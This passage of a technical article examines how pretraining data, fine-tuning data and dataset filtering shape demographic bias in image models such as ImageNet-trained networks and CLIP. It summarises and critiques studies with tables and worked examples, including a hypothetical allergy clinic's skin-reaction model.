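Tests on COCO gave a similar but less regular result. For recognising chairs, the network pretrained on scenes had an AUC of 0.84 and an FPR difference of −0.024, compared with 0.81 and −0.015 for MoCo. When the researchers raised the share of women in the pictures with chairs from 20% to 40%, the scene network's AUC stayed at 0.84 and its FPR difference shrank to −0.002. It was then more accurate and less biased than MoCo, although the initial gaps were only one or two percentage points.

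### Kinds of object missing from pretraining

To study underrepresentation, Wang and Russakovsky combined pairs of attributes into a single label. "Light hair", for example, could mean blond or brown hair. They pretrained one network to recognise only the first attribute and another only the second, then fine-tuned both on the combined label.

When a network was fine-tuned on 128 images, with each attribute appearing in half of the positive examples, it did worse on the attribute it had not learned in pretraining. Across 12 pairs, its AUC for that attribute averaged 0.124 lower than that of the network that had learned it. With 1,024 images, the difference was only 0.036.

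The researchers then made the unfamiliar attribute rare in the new data as well, including it in 10% of the positive examples. When they raised this share to 30%, the network caught up with the other one on six of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and on eight with 1,024.

A further test used ImageNet photographs. The task was to recognise 15 kinds of object in Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from a wide range of countries and incomes. The researchers compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on GeoDE, a dataset whose creators set out to make it geographically diverse. They fine-tuned each on 128 images and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five:

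| Pretraining | Fine-tuning images from Dollar Street | Fine-tuning images from COCO | Correct on Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10% | 90% | 8.4% |
| GeoDE | 10% | 90% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | 20% | 80% | 21.7% |

About 13 extra Dollar Street photographs more than made up for the less diverse pretraining. But in the last row, only the ImageNet network was fine-tuned on the better data. The GeoDE network might have improved just as much with the same photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of pretraining data stops mattering.

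The scores are also oddly low. Five random guesses from 15 labels would include the right one a third of the time, so the networks either chose from a longer list or had learned very little. The test covers household objects, so it is only indirect evidence about older people or people with dark skin.

### Why these results differ from those on bias transfer

Salman and colleagues found that a network's link between gender and age survived fine-tuning on data that contained no such link. But Wang and Russakovsky found that good fine-tuning data can remove most of a bias, and they think the results probably differ because Salman's team froze most of the layers.

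This accounts for some of the difference. When Salman and colleagues scattered yellow squares at random through the new data, the bias disappeared only if they fine-tuned every layer. But the link between gender and age persisted even after full fine-tuning. The amount of data can't fully explain that result either, because they used 10,000 faces, well above the 4,096 at which the networks in the eyebag test became equally biased.

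The kind of bias probably matters too. Salman's network predicted age both before and after fine-tuning, so it would already have had useful features for the task, some of them mixed with gender. Fine-tuning changes a network's features little when the network makes few errors at the start. Wang and Russakovsky's gender network had to learn a new attribute, which would produce larger errors and therefore larger changes to its features.

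The studies also used different fine-tuning data. The pictures in Salman's experiment with cats and dogs contained no people, so they could not correct the network's response to people, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's sets of faces always included both women and men.

Finally, Salman's team looked for any extra sensitivity to gender, while Wang and Russakovsky counted false positives. If a network raises a face's "eyebags" score from 0.30 to 0.35 because the person is a man, and the cut-off is 0.5, the network is sensitive to gender but produces no extra false positives.

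### Retraining the last layer

Some biases can be reduced with a much smaller change. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, 95% of the birds are on the background that matches their type. They then tested the network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background. The table gives the network's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

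| Training birds on the expected background | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained without any pictures of birds on the "wrong" background still learned to recognise the birds. Its mistakes came from giving the background too much weight, and training a new last layer on a balanced set of pictures can correct this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this works better with pictures the network has not already trained on.

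The method may be less useful for demographic gaps. Tan and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark, along with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training pictures. The table gives the worse-off group's score, as AUC × 100 for the two skin datasets and accuracy in per cent for the rest.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Ordinary fine-tuning | RandAugment | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
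| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| UTKFace, gender | Race | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| FairFace, ethnicity | Gender | 66.3 | 67.7 | 62.5 |
| Facet, visible face | Gender | 64.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 |
| HAM10000, skin cancer | Age | 84.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Fitz17k, skin cancer | Skin colour | 88.4 | 90.2 | 88.6 |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.1 |

A new last layer raised the worse-off group's score by about five points on Waterbirds but hardly at all on any dataset of people, and it lowered the score on four of them. Tan and colleagues suspect that a link between birds and backgrounds is easier to fix than a gap between groups of people, which can have several causes. Their groups also combine people with and without the label, so a rise in missed cases within a group could hide a drop in false positives.

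### Gender associations before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data that can overwrite a network's associations can also add new ones. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the features of six networks before and after full fine-tuning on COCO or the much larger Open Images.

One test resembles the Image Embedding Association Test. It measures whether a network places men closer to surfboards and women closer to fashion items, or the reverse. A second version replaces surfboards with cars. The table shows the scores of five networks before and after fine-tuning on Open Images. A positive score means a stereotyped association.

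| Network | Pretraining | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1k with labels | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k with labels | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet-1k without labels | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| MoCo | ImageNet-1k without labels | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BiT | Full ImageNet with labels | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

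The four networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k ended up much alike, although MoCo had started with far stronger associations than the others. All four lost the link between men and surfboards and finished with a similar link between men and cars. For ResNet-50 and SimCLR, the car association became statistically significant only after fine-tuning. Open Images therefore seems to have had more influence on these four networks than ImageNet-1k did. In BiT, by contrast, fine-tuning strengthened associations that were already strong.

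Ranjit and colleagues also calculated a *bias transfer score*. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured how similar a network's features were for pairs of image sets, such as "car" and "car with a man", and ranked the pairs by similarity. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, and 1 means fine-tuning left the order unchanged. With COCO, scores ranged from 0.07 for ResNet-18 to 0.87 for ResNet-50. With Open Images, they ranged from 0.27 for MoCo to 0.75 for BiT, and five of the six networks scored lower than with COCO.

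Ranjit and colleagues conclude that a larger fine-tuning dataset overwrites more of the pretrained associations. This fits the results for earrings and eyebags, but the evidence for it is weaker. The researchers used different test pictures for the two datasets, and the p-values for COCO match those for a ranking of only nine pairs. None of these tests measured errors, and a ranking ignores the size of the similarities, so the score would still be 1 if fine-tuning halved every similarity.

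### Skewed data in facial expression recognition

Facial expression recognition is a more realistic test of fine-tuning data because its training pictures contain strong stereotypes. AffectNet, a set of nearly 300,000 labelled faces from web searches, has about as many men as women overall, but 72% of its angry faces are men's.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022), in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, trained networks on this set without pretraining. For each emotion, they calculated by what fraction the network's success rate for a group fell below its rate for the best-recognised group, then averaged the results. If a network recognises 60% of angry men and 45% of angry women, the disparity for anger is 1 − 45/60, or 0.25.

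| Training data | Images | Disparity by gender | Disparity by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of AffectNet | 2,839 | 0.264 | 0.422 |
| 13% of AffectNet | 36,907 | 0.144 | 0.284 |
| Balanced by race | 32,452 | 0.177 | 0.297 |
| 36% of AffectNet | 102,204 | 0.157 | 0.289 |
| Balanced by gender | 117,790 | 0.091 | 0.273 |
| All of AffectNet | 283,901 | 0.133 | 0.268 |

Balancing by gender reduced the gender disparity by about two-fifths compared with a sample of similar size, but balancing by race did not reduce the racial disparity. More data reduced both disparities, even when the demographic proportions stayed the same. These networks never trained on ImageNet, so gaps as large as theirs can arise without any inherited bias.

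In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) took 198 ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned them on versions of AffectNet with controlled demographic skews. In some versions, they changed a group's share equally across all emotions. In others, they changed it only for happy faces, or in opposite directions for angry and sad ones.

Demographic skew affected the networks more when it differed between emotions than when it was the same for all of them. A uniform skew only makes a group scarce, whereas one that differs between emotions creates a spurious correlation between group and emotion. The skewed data also lowered the networks' accuracy, by up to about five percentage points in the gender experiments, so developers may not have to choose between accuracy and fairness here.

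The experiment shows that networks pretrained on ImageNet can end up with very different amounts of bias, depending on the fine-tuning data. It can't measure how much bias the pretrained weights contributed, because all 198 networks started from the same weights.

### Changing the starting weights instead

Several of these studies also compared ImageNet weights with other starting points. On CelebA, Wang and Russakovsky found that networks trained from scratch had smaller gaps between women and men than pretrained ones, but were much less accurate until they were trained on the full dataset. With 130,000 images, the starting point made little difference.

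Tan and colleagues found no such pattern on their seven datasets, where ImageNet weights generally raised accuracy but widened some gaps and narrowed others. Whether pretraining widens a gap therefore seems to depend on the task, and the clinic could not look up its effect on patch tests.

The comparison can also mislead if a network trained from scratch barely learns the task. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu et al., 2024) tested whether networks used artificial marks on medical scans as shortcuts. Networks trained from scratch seemed to resist the marks on chest X-rays, but mainly because they tended to predict "no lung mass" for every image. On CT scans, where half the images showed a mass, they relied on the marks about as much as ImageNet-pretrained networks did.

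In the same study, Juodelyte and colleagues also tested gender. They took 400 chest X-rays, half of them showing a partly collapsed lung, and controlled how often the patients with the condition were women. They compared ImageNet weights with weights from RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. The two did about equally well on test X-rays with the same correlation between gender and the condition. When the correlation was reversed, the ImageNet networks did worse, with an AUC about 0.12 lower on average.

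The link between being a woman and having a collapsed lung came from the 400 X-rays, not from ImageNet's photographs, but the network pretrained on ImageNet relied on it more. Pretrained weights can therefore affect a network's bias even when they don't carry that bias themselves, by making a shortcut in the new data easier or harder to learn. A developer who checks only whether ImageNet contains a particular stereotype would miss this effect.

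In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) suggest as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar kinds of images but does not stop it from using spurious correlations in its fine-tuning data. They also found that fine-tuning on a very small dataset without such a correlation can produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied dataset that contains it.

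### What to measure and what to change

The allergy clinic should first count its photographs by group and label, because the overall numbers of women and men would not show a link between gender and reactions.

The clinic needs separate rates for false positives and missed reactions when it measures each group's errors on photographs kept out of training, because a model can be equally accurate for two groups while over-diagnosing one and under-diagnosing the other. These rates are hard to measure with few photographs. If the clinic set aside a quarter of the gender-skewed photographs, only 20 would show women without a reaction, and each mistake on those would change the women's false positive rate by five percentage points. To measure a rate of about 10% to within five points, it would need around 140 such photographs.

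If the clinic finds a gap, it can repeat the fine-tuning with different pretrained weights and several random seeds. If the gap changes with the weights by more than it varies between seeds, it depends at least partly on pretraining. Otherwise, it probably comes from the clinic's own photographs or from the difficulty of the task.

In either case, the most promising remedy is to change the fine-tuning data. To lower women's share of the reactions from 80% to 70%, the clinic would need about 57 more photographs of men with a reaction, and the same number of women without one to keep the dataset even. To reach 50%, it would need 240 of each. Wang and Russakovsky suggest going beyond the proportions expected among future patients if correcting a bias requires it.

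A clinic that can't collect more photographs could keep 80 from each of the four combinations of gender and result, which would remove the correlation but leave only 320 images. A pretrained bias is more likely to survive fine-tuning on so few, so reweighting all 800 may be better, though it's worth testing both. For scarce groups, such as the clinic's patients with dark skin, reweighting is a poor substitute for new photographs because it adds no new examples to the 20 that show a reaction.

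Some changes to the training are also easy enough to try. RandAugment raised the score of the worse-off group on most of Tan and colleagues' datasets, including Fitz17k. The researchers left out colour-changing distortions, and the clinic should too, since its task depends on redness. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights, also made a difference. On Fitz17k, the worse-off group's AUC was 0.879 with the widely used Adam and 0.905 with a variant called AdamW.

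After any such change, the clinic should measure the other groups again. In a 2022 study, Dominguez-Catena's team balanced a second set of faces by race, and the link between gender and emotion in the data roughly doubled. If the clinic added photographs of young men to balance its reactions by gender, it could likewise create a new link between reactions and age.

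## Evidence from models trained on larger web datasets

Almost all ImageNet-1k models learned from the same photographs, so comparing them reveals little about how the people in those photographs affect a model. Developers have published hundreds of newer models, trained on about two dozen web datasets that differ in size, source and content. Researchers can check whether models trained on different data have different biases, and whether a model's associations match those in its training data.

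The newer datasets are hundreds or thousands of times as large as ImageNet-1k and have captions instead of category labels, so results from models trained on them may not apply to ImageNet. But these results can help test whether the mix of people in the pretraining data causes the associations in a model's features, which research on ImageNet has not settled.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Most of this research uses CLIP, a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and both produce lists of features of the same length. During training, the model receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and for each picture it calculates the probability that caption k is the right one:

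p_k = exp(v · t_k / T) / Σ_j exp(v · t_j / T)

Here v is the picture's features, t_k is the features of caption k, and T is a learned number that controls how much of the probability goes to the closest match. Training raises the probability of the true caption and lowers that of the others. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, features that respond to women help the model find the right caption, much as an angler's hands can help an ImageNet network recognise a tench.

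A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without fine-tuning, which is called *zero-shot* classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a tench", and the model chooses the caption whose features are closest to the picture's. There is no new final layer that could learn to ignore gender, so a gender association in the features can affect the answer directly.

OpenAI did not release the 400 million captioned images it used to train CLIP. The open-source project OpenCLIP has trained similar models on public datasets, including LAION-400M and the larger LAION-2B.

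### Gender in LAION-400M and in its models

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* compares the people in a training set with the associations of models trained on it. The researchers used software to find people in about 376 million images and discarded those who appeared too small to label, leaving 200 million boxes around people. Three AI models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers then used 100,000 of these labels, nearly all of them unanimous, to build a faster classifier for the full set. Two people checked 648 images and found no case where the classifier confused a man with a woman. However, it sometimes assigned a gender where the checkers saw too little to judge, for example from the clothes of someone mostly hidden.

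The researchers next took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor". For each word, they calculated the share of images that showed women, counting only images that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men, using an effect size like that of the Image Embedding Association Test.

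Across 2,261 words from Guilbeault and colleagues' list of social categories, the share of women in the data correlated at 0.84 with the model's association when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and at 0.75 and 0.80 with two other sets of test pictures. In a linear fit, the share of women therefore predicts 71%, 57% and 64% of the variation in the association. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The researchers also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produce 100 pictures for each word, and the data predicted 63% and 64% of the variation in how many showed women. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection related to LAION-400M, so this test assumes that the two collections have similar proportions.

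The researchers summarise these results as 60–70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. The percentage describes how well the data predict which words lean towards women or men, and by how much relative to each other. The prediction could be perfect even if a model doubled every gap in its training data, so the figure doesn't mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias.

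The correlation also has other possible explanations. Words that appear with women in LAION-400M probably appear with women in other web collections too, so a collection the model never trained on might predict the model's associations nearly as well. The gender classifier was also a fine-tuned model related to CLIP. If it labelled a half-hidden person in a nurse's uniform as female, the data's gender labels and the model's associations would match partly because both reflect the same stereotype, although the human check suggests that such cases are a minority.

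Even so, a close match across more than 2,000 words is much stronger evidence than ImageNet research has produced for a link between who appears in the data and what a model associates with them. This evidence covers only gender. The researchers did not label age, and their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

### Choice of data and size of model

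If the training data shape a model's associations, changing the data should affect those associations more than changing the network. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* tested this on 131 CLIP models spanning 55 network designs and 26 training sets. The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model, using pictures, words or both, then used regression to estimate how the effect size depended on the training set, the amount of data, the network design and the number of weights.

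Only the choice of data had a statistically significant effect. The researchers compared each family of datasets with CC12M, whose creators had replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person". Models trained on DFN, a collection filtered by a neural network, had effect sizes 0.61 higher on average than those trained on CC12M. For seven other families, including LAION, OpenAI's data and DataComp, the difference was between 0.31 and 0.40.

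Those seven are close together, so most of the effect comes from the contrast between CC12M, DFN and the rest, and a developer choosing between LAION and DataComp could expect little difference.

A higher effect size in this regression does not always mean more prejudice. One of the five kinds of test compares flowers with insects and another compares musical instruments with weapons. A model that learns more about the world will probably link flowers with pleasant things more strongly, and in the picture-only tests, the flower–insect effect rose with a model's accuracy on other tasks (r = 0.55). In the gender test, the expected bias is a link between women and pleasant things, so a higher score means a more favourable association for women.

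A test based on errors ranked DFN very differently. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how well 194 models could tell, without fine-tuning, whether people in CelebA photographs had blond hair. They scored each model on its worst group, which was usually blond men. Models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average score of any dataset, at 86.2%. The two results do not contradict each other, because a model can associate groups with pleasant or unpleasant things and still recognise a blond man, but they do mean that which datasets rank as less biased depends on the test.

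Sarridis and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to score higher on the hair test, with a correlation of 0.48. But when they compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse in 16 of 26 cases, and the average change was a drop of about half a percentage point. Larger networks probably scored higher overall because developers tend to train them on more or better data. The amount of training data had a slightly higher correlation with the score, 0.57.

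*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared fewer models but matched them more closely. It tested two network sizes trained on three datasets (OpenAI's, LAION-400M and LAION-2B) and measured how often each model gave crime-related labels to photographs of different groups in FairFace and PATA. PATA, unlike FairFace, shows people in scenes such as offices. If a model gives crime-related labels to 12% of men and 8% of women, the gap is (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.08, or 0.5. For race, the gap is averaged over all pairs of groups.

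| Training data | Network | Gender gap, FairFace | Gender gap, PATA | Race gap, FairFace | Race gap, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | Smaller | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | Larger | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| LAION, 400 million | Smaller | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| LAION, 400 million | Larger | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| LAION, 2 billion | Smaller | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
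| LAION, 2 billion | Larger | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

The larger network had a much smaller gender gap than the smaller network when trained on OpenAI's data, but a much larger gap when trained on LAION-400M. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B widened the gap in six of the eight comparisons. More data of the same kind can contain the same imbalance or a worse one, and *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that hateful content in the captions increased from LAION-400M to LAION-2B.

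Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data is the main driver of bias. The table better supports the weaker claim that larger models and datasets are not automatically fairer. Changing the size of the network often changed the gap as much as changing the source did. The gaps are also unstable, because the models gave crime labels to only 3% to 13% of the photographs. If a model labels 4% of men and 1% of women as criminals, the gap is 3, but it falls to 1 if the figure for women rises to 2%.

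### Balancing the data before training

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and balanced versions of WebLI, Google's web dataset, and compared the models' biases. ImageNet research lacks this kind of experiment.

They distinguished two kinds of bias. *Representation bias* is a gap between a group's share of the data and a target share. *Association bias* is a gap between groups in how often a label applies:

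|P(y = 1 | s = 1) − P(y = 1 | s = 0)|

Here s indicates whether a person belongs to the group, and y is the label. If 10% of the pictures of men and 2% of the pictures of women show pilots, the association bias for "pilot" is 0.08.

Their method gives each example a weight, q, which sets its chance of staying in the dataset. It looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero, where π is the target share:

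E[q (s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q (s − π) y] ≈ 0

If 80 pictures of pilots show men and 20 show women, and the target is 50% each, the sum for pilots is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. Keeping only a quarter of the pictures of men reduces the sum to 20 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. The method also has to balance the other occupations and the overall numbers of women and men. In practice, it removed only about 10% of the examples.

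In one version of the data, the researchers also removed links between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, a model might associate machines with men, learn that cockpits look like machines, and so link pilots with men even if the pilots in the data were balanced by gender.

The researchers measured representation bias by testing whether each model matched 8,000 random ImageNet-1k pictures more closely with "man" or "woman". A model should favour neither word when a picture contains no evidence of gender. Some of the pictures contain people, but the comparison is still fair because every model was tested on the same ones. Training on more examples of the original data did not reduce the models' preference for one word over the other. Balancing the data reduced it, and balancing the related objects as well reduced it further.

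Balancing also helped with associations between gender and occupations, but including the related objects made the result worse. The researchers suspect that the method could not meet so many conditions at once. Longer training on the original data strengthened the associations.

The timing of the balanced data mattered too. In some runs, the researchers switched between original and balanced data partway through the billion training examples. The model's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended heavily on which data came last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Associations with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether it came first or last. A link between men and fish is an association like those with occupations, so a short period of fine-tuning may not be enough to remove it. Even the final 10% was 100 million examples, far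 more than most developers have for fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples from a filtered version of WebLI. They showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

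| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose one gender about 69% of the time for its most skewed occupation, and the model trained on balanced data did so about 65% of the time. Balancing the data therefore reduced the skew, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations in LAION-400M. But most of the association remained, as it did with the edited ImageNet photographs. Some of it may come from people the labelling software missed or from cues the researchers did not balance.

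SigLIP became slightly more accurate after balancing. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the rate at which its top five choices included the right caption for a COCO picture rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. In the earlier CLIP models, balancing improved object classification but made matching pictures with captions less accurate. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this pattern to the loss of pictures of people, who appear in over 40% of caption-matching test examples but in few object test examples.

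### From pretrained associations to finished systems

Bias in a pretrained CLIP model can carry over to a task even when the model isn't adapted for it. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found this in zero-shot retrieval, where a model searches for pictures that match a text or texts that match a picture.

*From Global to Local* did not find the same relationship after adaptation. The researchers chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They froze both models and trained only a small two-layer network between them. They calculated 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation, using several measures and traits such as gender and skin colour. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and most were weak.

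With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But 28 tests should produce one or two significant results by chance, and none was significant. A strong, general link between the two kinds of bias is therefore unlikely in systems built this way.

The adapted models may have become too similar for their original differences to matter. The average similarity between the models' features rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 after it, where 1 means that two models represent the same resemblances between pictures. This convergence would hide differences between the models without removing a bias they all shared. If all ten CLIP models linked men with cars, all ten adapted systems could do so too, and the correlation would still be zero.

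A pretrained model's overall bias score may also be a poor guide to its bias on a particular task. The researchers grouped the test pictures by content and found that the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars. A developer who chose that model for its overall score could find that the finished system showed more gender bias than expected when describing musicians.

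The results could also depend on which categories appear in the fine-tuning data. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, studied cases in which a model often mistakes one kind of object for another but rarely makes the opposite mistake. Fine-tuning corrected this imbalance for the categories it included, but the inherited preference persisted for the others. The study concerned objects rather than groups of people, but its result is consistent with the tennis-ball and chain-link biases that survived in networks fine-tuned on data without either object.

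### ImageNet's influence on newer datasets

Training on a larger dataset does not necessarily remove ImageNet's influence, because developers have used ImageNet to choose which web images to keep. Meta built the training set for DINOv2, a 2023 model that learns without labels, partly by searching a large pool of web images for ones similar to those in ImageNet and other curated collections. If an ImageNet picture shows a man holding a tench, the closest matches may well show other men holding fish. This is a prediction based on how such a search works, and researchers could test it by comparing the people in the retrieved images with those in the whole pool.

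ImageNet also affects how web datasets are filtered. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition to select the best training data from 12.8 billion captioned web pictures. Entrants all train the same CLIP model on their selections and are scored on 38 tests, including ImageNet and six variants of it. The organisers combined two filters to make their own selection, DataComp-1B, which produced a model with 79.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's model of the same design.

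A score of this kind is higher for data that help a model recognise objects, whoever appears in the pictures. Removing pictures of people may even raise the score, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that models classified objects better when trained on fewer pictures of people.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured how one common filter changes the mix of people in a dataset. The filter uses OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption and keeps the top 30%. Gadre and colleagues used this type of filter in their best selection, and LAION's creators used a similar one. Hong and colleagues applied it to a sample of the DataComp pool and used Amazon's face-analysis software to label the person's gender and age in about 11,000 single-face pictures.

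The sample had 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share of men rose from about 59% to 62%. The equivalent step for ImageNet was checking by paid workers, and nobody knows how much that changed the balance between men and women. Under a second labelling method, the filter also kept men's pictures slightly more often than women's, at 28% compared with 25%.

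The filter kept a larger share of pictures of men among older people and of women among the youngest. This would tend to strengthen the existing pattern of women looking younger than men in web pictures. The filter also favoured pictures with English captions and those from Western websites. It removed pictures of people who appeared Asian most often and pictures of people who appeared Black least often, so it did not consistently favour white people, the largest group.

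These figures describe a filter that uses CLIP rather than ImageNet's photographs. ImageNet contributed indirectly, as one of the tests on which this kind of filter appeared successful. To measure ImageNet's direct effect, researchers would need to do a similar count before and after selecting pictures that resemble ImageNet's.
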